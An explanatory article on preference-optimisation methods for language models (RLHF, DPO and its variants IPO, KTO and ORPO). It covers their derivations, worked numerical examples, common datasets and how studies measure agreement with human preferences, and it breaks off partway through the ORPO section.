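# How well preference-optimisation methods such as DPO match human preferences

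## Background: learning from human comparisons

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on answers that a rater preferred or rejected, usually in pairs that respond to the same prompt. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023. Its variants include IPO, KTO, ORPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, and researchers often write \*PO for the whole family. The methods grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older and more elaborate procedure that became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Both aim to bring a model's answers closer to what people want. Researchers disagree about how far the newer methods succeed, partly because their tests measure different things, and partly because most of those tests use another model instead of a person to judge the answers.

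### Probabilities and imitation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write an answer, the software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

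$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the model and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens already written. Many papers call the model the "policy", a term from reinforcement learning. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, its probability is their product, 0.18.

Because the token probabilities are multiplied together, a longer answer gets a much lower probability even when each token is just as likely. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.35, while a hundred give about 0.00003. Some researchers correct for this by taking the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and dividing by the number of tokens. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, point out that it is unclear how to draw answers from the length-corrected probabilities, so a figure based on them may not describe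 what the model writes.

After its initial training on web text, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large untuned model given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied the right name, then continued with stray facts and fragments of web text. The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with good example answers and trains the model to imitate those answers by raising the probability of each next token in them.

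*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) identifies three limits of imitation. SFT penalises an invented fact no more heavily than a harmless choice between synonyms. It trains the model to copy all the examples, including the poor ones. And a model trained only to continue human text can perform worse when it has to continue its own. Comparisons also provide examples of what to avoid, which SFT lacks.

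### Why people compare answers

A developer could ask people to score each answer, say from 1 to 5, but one person's 4 is another's 3, and the same person may grade more harshly at some times than at others. Comparisons are often easier to make and more reliable than scores, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, and developers commonly train on them. People have complex intuitions about helpfulness in conversation that are easy to draw out but hard to write down as rules. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, expected human feedback to help most in cases like this.

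Comparisons also lose information. Many labelling interfaces let raters say how strongly they prefer one answer, but developers usually reduce this to a win or loss before training. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons where the rater had picked the weakest available strength and weighted the rest equally, so a clear win counted the same as a modest one. Lambert stresses that the "chosen" answer is only better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong.

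To get from wins and losses back to something like a score, nearly everyone uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each answer has a hidden score, or reward, $r$, and that the chance of a rater preferring one answer depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

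If answer A has a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, so raters should prefer A about 73% of the time. With equal scores the chance is 50%, and with a gap of 3 it is about 95%. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt leaves the gaps unchanged. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

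The formula is a working approximation. It rules out cycles in which raters tend to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, but people do produce such cycles when they judge different pairs on different qualities. In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) also say that real data violate the assumption that a single score fits everyone.

### RLHF in three steps

The standard procedure begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Later training starts from the resulting model. A frozen copy of that model, called the reference model, is kept to measure how much the model changes during this training.

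In the next step people compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices. The reward model is typically a copy of the SFT model with a new output layer that returns a single number instead of a next token. Training adjusts it to make the following loss small, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

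This loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the human's choice, so it is higher when that probability is lower. A reward model that scores the chosen answer 2 and the rejected answer 1 has a loss of 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (traditionally one named PPO, for proximal policy optimization) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The goal is to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference model:

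$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence in the penalty compares the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model assign to the same answer. It is the log of the trained model's probability divided by the reference model's, averaged over answers generated by the trained model. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as their probabilities differ more. The penalty multiplies this divergence by the setting β (beta), so a larger β penalises the same divergence more heavily.

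A simple example shows the trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, with rewards 2 and 1, and the reference model writes each half the time, for an expected reward of 1.5. Training the model to write the better answer 90% of the time would raise the expected reward to 1.9, at a KL divergence of about 0.37. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.04, so the total rises to 1.86. With β at 2, the penalty is 0.74 and the total falls to 1.16, which is worse than leaving the model unchanged.

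The penalty is needed because the reward measures what people like only roughly, and only for answers similar to those people compared. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. For text very different from that, the comparisons no longer determine the score.

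This process requires several models and a delicate training loop. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method that trains the language model directly on the comparison pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

### Offline and online training

In offline training, which includes the basic form of DPO, the developer fixes the set of answer pairs in advance. Often both answers in a pair were written by other models or by an earlier version of the model being trained. In online training, the model keeps writing new answers as it changes, and a person, a reward model or another language model judges them during training. The last step of RLHF is online even when the human comparisons used to train the reward model are months old, because the reward model scores new answers.

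Some methods fall between offline and online training. Bai and colleagues updated their reward models and language models roughly every week for about five weeks, each time collecting new comparisons from raters who used the new models. Papers also differ in what they call offline. Stiennon and colleagues described their own labelling as offline because they sent comparisons out in large batches, though their reinforcement learning scored new summaries throughout.

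The distinction matters because a fixed set of pairs gives no information about answers unlike those in it. If no pair contains the kind of answer people would like best, nothing in offline training directs the model towards it. With an online method, the model may produce that answer by chance and be rewarded for it, provided the judge recognises it. Raheja and Pochhi discuss this as coverage, meaning how well the data span the answers a model might write.

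### Three things a match can mean

A claim that a model trained on comparisons matches human preferences could be about ranking. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs already judged by people in which the model gives the chosen answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Measuring it requires only the probabilities that the model assigns to existing text, with no new answers or raters.

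The claim could also be that people prefer the model's answers to new prompts over some alternative. This is what users notice, and a model can rank pairs well without achieving it. Suppose a model gives the chosen answer of a pair a probability of 0.002 and the rejected one 0.001. It has ranked the pair correctly, but nearly all of its probability lies on other answers, which people might like less than either answer in the pair. A model can also rank the pair incorrectly, almost never write either answer, and usually produce something better than both.

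Pooled comparisons can hide disagreement between people. Suppose 60 people in 100 want short answers to medical questions and 40 want thorough ones. A model that always answers briefly will win 60% of comparisons against a thorough rival, but it will disappoint the same 40 people every time. A 60% preference could also come from a hundred people who each slightly prefer brevity, and the Bradley–Terry model assigns both cases the same score gap of about 0.4. Most public datasets offer little help in telling these cases apart because, as Chen and colleagues observe, they either rely on one rater per pair or release only the combined verdict. The raters are also not a random sample of humanity. Paid workers do much of the labelling for the most popular models, and Lambert considers it an open question whether such workers follow their instructions or their own values.

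A method can therefore do well on one of these and badly on another, and evidence for one does not support the others without further argument.

### The recurring data

Four datasets turn up again and again in this research, and they differ in who did the preferring.

For the Reddit TL;DR dataset, Stiennon and colleagues hired people to choose the better of two short summaries of a Reddit post and released 64,832 of their judgements. For HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless"), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model and pick one of two replies at each turn. The dataset contains roughly 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harm. In the harm comparisons, workers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply, so training for harmlessness requires reversing their choices.

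SafeRLHF, from Peking University, also has human labels. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked crowdworkers to rank two answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Separating the two is sensible because clear instructions for a crime are helpful but also harmful. The labels in a larger, later release of 166,800 preferences are less purely human, because Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, showed annotators labels and analysis suggested by OpenAI's GPT-4 before the annotators settled on their own.

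The UltraFeedback dataset (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) contains no human labels. It has 63,967 instructions, each with four answers drawn from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Developers commonly turn these scores into pairs by taking the top-scoring answer as the chosen one and a random lower-scoring answer as the rejected one. A model that learns such pairs perfectly has learned GPT-4's preferences, which reflect human preferences only to the extent that GPT-4 scores answers as people would.

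### Win rates and automatic judges

The usual measure of a model's output is its win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers its answer to a rival's. Two equally good models should each win about half the time. A win rate is meaningful only if the rival is known, because beating a weak rival 80% of the time may be less impressive than beating a strong one 55% of the time. The rival may be another trained model, the SFT model from which training started, or an answer already in the dataset. Stiennon and colleagues, for instance, had people compare their model's summaries with the ones that the Reddit posters had written.

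Measuring a win rate also requires a judge to choose between answers. Chen and colleagues call the human win rate the gold standard, but note that it is expensive to measure and varies with the pool of workers. Most studies therefore use one of two kinds of automatic judge. The first is a general language model that is given a prompt and two answers and told to pick the better one. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, used GPT-4 in this way and randomly swapped the order of the answers so that any bias towards the first one would not skew the result.

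The other kind is a reward model, which scores each answer separately, and the answer with the higher score wins. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, trained models on SafeRLHF, had them answer prompts from HH-RLHF, and scored the answers with a small public reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They counted wins against the dataset's chosen answer and, separately, against the SFT model's answer. A human rater had preferred the dataset's chosen answer to its alternative, but no person compared it with the trained models' answers.

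Automatic judges are cheap enough to run on thousands of answers from hundreds of training runs, but they have their own biases, including one toward longer answers. They also allow a developer to train on UltraFeedback, judge the result with GPT-4, and report a high win rate on "human preferences" without any person comparing two answers.

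## The case for direct training on comparisons: DPO

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafael Rafailov, Archit Sharma, Eric Mitchell and colleagues at Stanford University argued that RLHF's separate reward model is unnecessary. For any reward, a known formula describes the language model that best balances the reward against the KL penalty. The formula can also be inverted to give the reward for which a particular language model would be the best possible. A developer can therefore train the language model directly with the loss normally used to train a reward model. If certain assumptions hold, the result is the model that RLHF is meant to produce.

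### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the RLHF objective, the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. Written out for a single prompt $x$, it is

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

The best possible model, the one that maximises this, is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

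In words, take the reference model's probability of each answer, multiply it by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, and divide by the total, $Z(x)$, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no other model does better, rewrite the objective in terms of $\pi^*$. It becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The first term is the same whatever model the developer picks. The KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two models are identical, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$.

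In the earlier example, the prompt has two equally likely answers with rewards of 2 and 1. With β at 2, the formula gives the better answer a probability of 62%. The objective is about 1.56, higher than if the model were left unchanged or the probability were raised to 90%. With β at 0.1, the best model writes the better answer more than 99.99% of the time.

With only two answers, $Z(x)$ is easy to compute. A real language model would need a sum over every answer it could write, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{47}$ possible answers of just ten tokens. For this reason RLHF approaches $\pi^*$ by trial and error. Rafailov and his colleagues instead took the logarithm of the formula and solved it for the reward:

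$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome $Z(x)$ is still there. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the term cancels:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho^*(y_c) - \beta \log \rho^*(y_r)\big), \qquad \rho^*(y) = \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

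This equation links what raters choose to the probabilities of the best model, with no reward in it. The last step is to put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$ (θ stands for its adjustable weights) and to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. That gives the DPO loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(y_c) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_r)\big), \qquad \rho_\theta(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

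DPO uses the reward model's loss but replaces the reward model's score with β times the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability of the answer to the reference model's. This quantity is the implicit reward, hence the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

The paper contains a proof that restricting rewards to this form does not limit the preferences they can express. Adding the same constant to all the scores for a prompt changes neither the raters' predicted choices nor the best model. In each group of reward functions that differ only by such constants, exactly one has the form of an implicit reward, as long as the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. The derivation also works when raters rank more than two answers, if Bradley–Terry is replaced with its generalisation, the Plackett–Luce model.

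### One pair worked through

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one −18. The reference model is then about 7.4 times ($e^2$) as likely to write the rejected answer as the chosen one. After some training, the log-probabilities are −19 for the chosen answer and −21 for the rejected one.

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
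| Reference model's log-probability | −20 | −18 |
| Trained model's log-probability | −19 | −21 |
| Change | +1 | −3 |
| Implicit reward (β × change) | 0.1 | −0.3 |

The gap between the implicit rewards, or scaled margin, is 0.1 − (−0.3) = 0.4. The logistic function turns this into a probability of about 0.60 that a rater prefers the chosen answer, and the loss is −log 0.60, or about 0.513. At the start of training the two models were identical, so both implicit rewards were zero, the predicted probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.693. The trained model is now 7.4 times more likely to write the chosen answer than the rejected one.

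The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability. If the log-probabilities had moved to −22 and −24, the changes would be −2 and −6. The scaled margin would still be 0.4 and the loss would be the same, even though the trained model would be less likely than the reference model to write the chosen answer.

### What each training step does

The gradient of a loss is the direction in which the model's weights would have to move to increase it fastest, and training moves them the opposite way. For DPO, with $\hat r$ for the implicit reward, the gradient is

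$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_r) - \hat r(x,y_c)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\Big]$$

One term in the bracket raises the log-probability of the chosen answer, and the other lowers that of the rejected answer. Both terms update the same weights, so they can interfere, and each answer's log-probability may change differently than it would under its own term alone.

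The factor in front of the bracket scales the update. It is β times the probability that the implicit rewards currently assign to the wrong choice. That probability is 0.5 for every pair at the start and 0.40 for the worked pair after training. It would be about 0.95 for a pair with a margin of −3 and 0.05 for one with a margin of +3, so training gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward still gets wrong.

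This weighting appears to matter. The Stanford team also tried unlikelihood training, a simpler method that raises the probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones without the weighting. When summarising Reddit posts, the resulting model wrote a word or two and then repeated "when" until it reached its length limit.

The weighting also determines where training settles when raters disagree. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer the first answer and the dataset contains all 100 verdicts. Sixty copies of the pair push one way and forty the other, and the pushes balance at a margin of about 0.405, almost exactly where the worked pair stands. Chen and colleagues give the general result. If a share $p$ of raters prefers the chosen answer, the ideal outcome of both DPO and RLHF satisfies

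$$\frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When $p$ is 0.6 and β is 0.1, the last factor is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. Raising $p$ to 0.9 makes it about 3.5 billion. Spread over two answers of a hundred tokens each, that larger factor changes a typical token's probability by only around 12%.

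### What the equivalence with RLHF assumes

The derivation establishes that DPO and RLHF have the same best model. Whether two actual training runs both arrive there depends on several conditions.

DPO depends on people's preferences fitting the Bradley–Terry model. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, describe RLHF as relying on two approximations: that a score for each answer can replace comparisons between answers, and that a reward model fitted to old answers will also score new ones correctly. DPO avoids the second approximation but still relies on the first.

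There also has to be enough data to know how often people prefer each answer. With only one verdict per pair, the observed share of people preferring the chosen answer is 100%, even if the true share is 60%. A share of 100% makes the formula's ideal ratio infinite. Chen and colleagues warn against treating one rater's verdict as a unanimous preference, which would take many more verdicts to establish.

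DPO relies on the assumption that training reaches the lowest possible loss, known as exact optimisation. RLHF applies the KL penalty at every step of its reinforcement learning. Raheja and Pochhi point out that in DPO the KL constraint holds only at the optimum, so a model that hasn't reached it isn't guaranteed to have the best trade-off between reward and divergence.

The language model must also be able to represent the best model. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, note that the derivation lets the probability of every answer to every prompt vary freely. Real models have far fewer weights than there are possible answers, so changing one probability changes others.

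This last condition does not always count against DPO. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO and RLHF mathematically, assuming infinite data and exact optimisation. When the reward model and the language model are both flexible enough, the two methods do equally well. When only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF and sometimes better, because it trains on the comparisons directly instead of through the weaker model. The paper cites a realistic example of this situation, a language model with 175 billion parameters trained with a reward model of 6 billion. When the language model is the limited one, RLHF has the advantage.

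A more general argument for direct training comes from information theory. A reward model is computed from the comparisons, so it cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do, and it may contain less. Sampling new answers from the language model adds no human judgements either. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) make this argument and prove that DPO and RLHF reach the same result if the reward model and the language model can express the same set of rewards. They present this as a puzzle, though, because methods with a separate reward model and fresh samples usually did better than direct training in the published studies they reviewed.

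Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue for a further condition, that the reference model must not lean too heavily towards rejected answers. In the worked pair, with β at 0.5 and 60% of raters preferring the chosen answer, the factor in the formula is only $1.5^2$, or 2.25. The ideal model would therefore still be 3.3 times more likely to write the rejected answer than the chosen one. But the formula also describes the ideal outcome of RLHF, so both methods have this fault at that optimum. The example is better evidence that the RLHF objective can leave people's preferences unmet than that DPO departs from that objective.

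### The original experiments

Rafailov and his colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, GPT-2-large was given the first few words of a film review and had to continue it as a positive review. An existing sentiment classifier took the place of the human rater. For each of 25,000 openings, the team generated four continuations and formed all six possible pairs. The chosen answer in each pair was the one the classifier scored as more positive.

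Since the classifier supplied the true reward, the team could measure how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence. Across 22 training runs with different settings, DPO earned the highest reward at every level of divergence. It beat both PPO with a learned reward model and PPO given the classifier's scores directly. The second result is more informative because errors in a reward model cannot explain it, so PPO must have optimised the objective less well. The experiment supports the claim that DPO solves the mathematical problem efficiently, but it provides little evidence about human preferences, which are harder to capture than whether a review is positive.

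For summarisation, the team took a 6-billion-parameter GPT-J model that had already gone through SFT on Reddit summaries and trained it on the human comparisons in the TL;DR dataset. GPT-4 then judged its summaries against ones written by people. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, each at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token. At higher temperatures, which make the choice more random, PPO's win rate fell steeply, at worst to the level of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. DPO's highest win rate also exceeded that of "best of N", a compute-heavy baseline that samples many answers from the SFT model and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. Further SFT on the summaries people had preferred barely helped.

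The team then gave the same two models news articles, which neither had seen in preference training. At temperature 0, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the dataset's own summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO's. Both models lost most of these comparisons, but DPO's lead over PPO grew.

The dialogue experiment used single-turn conversations from HH-RLHF and a smaller model, Pythia-2.8B. No SFT model existed for this dataset, so the team made one by training Pythia on the chosen replies. GPT-4 compared each method's replies with the dataset's chosen ones. DPO was the only computationally efficient method to improve on the chosen replies, and it matched or beat taking the best of 128 samples. The comparison with PPO is weaker here because the team could not get a publicly available PPO model to outperform untuned Pythia, and used best of 128 as a rough substitute.

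GPT-4's verdicts were sometimes wrong. In one example from the paper, the prompt was "what is 7 plus 2" and the dataset's chosen reply was "11". The DPO model answered nine, then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 chose the reply of "11", calling it direct and accurate. A small human study in the same paper checked GPT-4's judgements of summaries, but not of dialogue.

The results were good evidence that DPO, a much simpler method, could match PPO on small models. Its four-point lead in summarisation is modest and depends on how well the team's PPO baseline was working. But the team had hardly tuned β for DPO, so its scores may have been too low.

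### Why developers adopted it

Much of DPO's appeal is practical. It trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, without a reward model or newly generated answers. For each pair, the loss needs only the log-probabilities of both answers under the trained model and the reference model. The reference model never changes, so a developer can compute its log-probabilities in advance. The DPO paper includes the loss as a short PyTorch function, with about six lines of calculation. The paper's default settings were a β of 0.1 (0.5 for summarisation), a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of one millionth.

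DPO let groups without the staff or hardware for RLHF train on comparisons, and many did. In early 2024, Park and colleagues found that nine of the top ten models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, had been trained with DPO.

DPO remains in use, often as one of several training stages. *WildTrace* (2026) lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three main techniques in current training recipes. The small model in *Limite 1B* (2026) was trained with a single pass of offline DPO, in a variant that averages over tokens to avoid favouring longer or shorter answers. The Allen Institute for AI trained its open models Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

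The pairs in these newer recipes can be very different from human comparisons. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), part of OLMo 3's DPO data consists of 125,000 pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. The developers assumed that the larger model's answer was better. DPO can train on such pairs just as it can on human judgements, but the mathematics then guarantees, at best, that the trained model matches the developers' assumption.

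## The case for better loss functions: IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO

DPO's guarantee depends on assumptions that often don't hold for real data. Within a year of DPO's release, several groups argued that its loss has specific faults and that fixing them would bring models closer to what people want. Four of the best-known replacements are IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO.

The worked pair from the previous section helps to compare them. The trained model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −19 and the rejected one −21, while the reference model gives them −20 and −18. Two of the methods also use length, so suppose that the chosen answer has 20 tokens and the rejected one 30. Write $\Delta$ for the change in an answer's log-probability relative to the reference model:

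$$\Delta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\Delta$ is +1 for the chosen answer $y_c$ and −3 for the rejected answer $y_r$, so the DPO loss, $-\log \sigma\big(\beta[\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)]\big)$, is 0.513 at β = 0.1.

### IPO: a finite target

Most datasets record only one judgment per pair, so every preference looks unanimous, and DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, without ever reaching a minimum. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues pointed out that if one answer always wins, DPO's ideal model never writes the other, however large β is. β should keep the model near the reference model, but it has no effect on such a pair. Even three judgments per pair would often not help, because if 80% of people prefer an answer, all three raters will prefer it about half the time.

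The same formula describes RLHF's ideal model, but "A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" argues that RLHF is partly protected by accident, because its reward model never fits unanimous preferences perfectly and so its scores stay finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

They traced the fault to what the two methods maximise. If $p$ is the chance that an answer beats a rival, DPO and RLHF in effect maximise the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper limit. Raising $p$ from 99% to 99.33% counts for as much as raising it from 50% to 60%. IPO (identity preference optimisation) maximises $p$ itself, minus the usual KL penalty. Since $p$ cannot exceed 1, the penalty always has some force. The loss for one pair is

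$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Here β is the weight on the KL penalty (τ in the paper). The loss is the squared difference between the pair's margin and a fixed target, $1/(2\beta)$. The 2 appears because each pair enters the derivation twice, once in each order, with targets of $1/\beta$ and 0, and the total squared error is smallest at their midpoint.

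In the example pair, the margin is 1 − (−3) = 4. At β = 0.1, IPO's target margin is 5, so the loss is 1. A margin of 6 would also give a loss of 1, and IPO would then reduce the margin towards 5, whereas DPO would keep increasing it. If 60 of 100 raters preferred the first answer, IPO would settle at a margin of 1 and DPO at about 4. If all the raters preferred it, IPO would settle at 5, while DPO would keep increasing the margin indefinitely.

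A finite target can also be too small. Chen and colleagues show that a model can reach zero IPO loss and still rank a pair wrongly if the reference model favoured the rejected answer strongly enough. At β = 0.5 the target is 1, and the ideal model for the worked pair would still be 2.7 times as likely to write the rejected answer as the preferred one. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) adds that IPO, like DPO, controls only the gap between the two answers, so both probabilities can still drift far from the reference model's.

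Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues first tested IPO on toy problems with two to four possible answers, using no language model or judge. In one problem, answer A beat B and C, and B beat C. DPO put all its probability on A at every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference model when β was large. This shows the fault clearly, but each training run lasted 18,000 steps on three comparisons. Developers usually make only a few passes over their data, and the paper acknowledges that stopping early also limits overfitting.

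IPO remains useful to theorists because its ideal model has an explicit formula even when preferences do not fit Bradley–Terry. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses that formula to separate the effect of the reference model from the effect of how developers sample training answers.

### KTO: single labels instead of pairs

In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) addressed a different problem, which is that comparisons are scarce and expensive, while simple labels of good or bad are cheap and plentiful. They also trained seven models with an offline version of PPO that used no reward model, only a reward of +1 for every chosen answer and −1 for every rejected one. Surprisingly, it did as well as DPO on all but the largest model, perhaps because the shape of the loss mattered more than the comparisons.

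KTO's loss function takes its shape from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. The theory holds that people see an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point. Each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before, and losses weigh more than gains. In experiments with monetary gambles, the median person weighted a loss about 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain.

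KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) replaces the original curve, which is numerically unstable in training, with the logistic function. The value of an answer is

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta[\Delta(y) - z_0]\big) & \text{if the label is good} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta[z_0 - \Delta(y)]\big) & \text{if the label is bad} \end{cases}$$

The loss is $\lambda_D - v$ for a good answer and $\lambda_U - v$ for a bad one, averaged over the dataset. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ (for "desirable" and "undesirable") set how much each kind of label counts, and β sets how quickly the value levels off. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model. Measuring it properly would require generating new answers from the model, so KTO estimates it from mismatched prompts and answers in the same training batch.

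With β at 0.1, both weights at 1 and $z_0$ at 0, the chosen answer in the worked pair has a loss of 0.475 and the rejected one 0.426. If $z_0$ were 2, the chosen answer's loss would be 0.525, because its log-probability would have risen less than the model's typical answer's. The comparison with $z_0$ stops training from lowering the loss by raising the probability of good and bad answers alike.

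DPO gives the most weight to the examples the model gets most wrong, whereas KTO gives them little because its logistic curve is flat at both ends. This helps when an example is mislabelled but hurts when it is correct and hard to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore expect DPO to do better on clean, consistent comparisons and KTO to do better on noisy or contradictory ones.

KTO's link to human psychology is looser than its name suggests. The weights on good and bad answers both default to 1, which removes loss aversion, and on most benchmarks the team got better results by giving good answers slightly more total weight than bad ones. They also say that people almost certainly do not value text the way they value money.

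The weights are more useful for unbalanced data. When there are ten bad answers for every good one, the team recommends setting $\lambda_D$ to 10–15 times $\lambda_U$. In one experiment, they discarded 90% of the good answers, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO on the remaining data still outperformed one trained with DPO.

In the main comparison, GPT-4 chose between each model's answers and the dataset answers that SFT would have imitated. After SFT, KTO and DPO did about equally well on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. Without SFT, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, significantly on two of them, but the methods did not differ significantly on the smaller Pythia models. In a separate test with Mistral-7B, KTO won 65% of comparisons with the dataset answers and DPO won 60%. When the researchers kept only one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of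 the data, KTO still won 63%, though that lead over DPO is within the margin of error.

The largest gain was in mathematics. After training on UltraFeedback, the KTO model solved 53.5% of the school problems in the GSM8K benchmark, compared with 40.0% for the DPO model. These problems have checkable answers, so the result does not depend on a judge's taste, but it measures mathematical accuracy rather than preference. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO's lead over DPO was wider with human judges than with automatic ones, a finding more relevant to what people want.

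Single labels also suit tasks where nobody has compared two answers. *MR-Align* (2025), for example, builds on KTO to make reasoning models more factual.

### ORPO: one stage instead of two

DPO normally follows a round of SFT. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) argued that this round partly works against the goal of preference tuning, because SFT raises the probability of the example answers but nothing in its loss lowers the probability of bad ones. They tested this by fine-tuning a small model, OPT-350M, on only the chosen replies in HH-RLHF. The log-probability of the rejected replies also rose, and sometimes exceeded that of the chosen ones.

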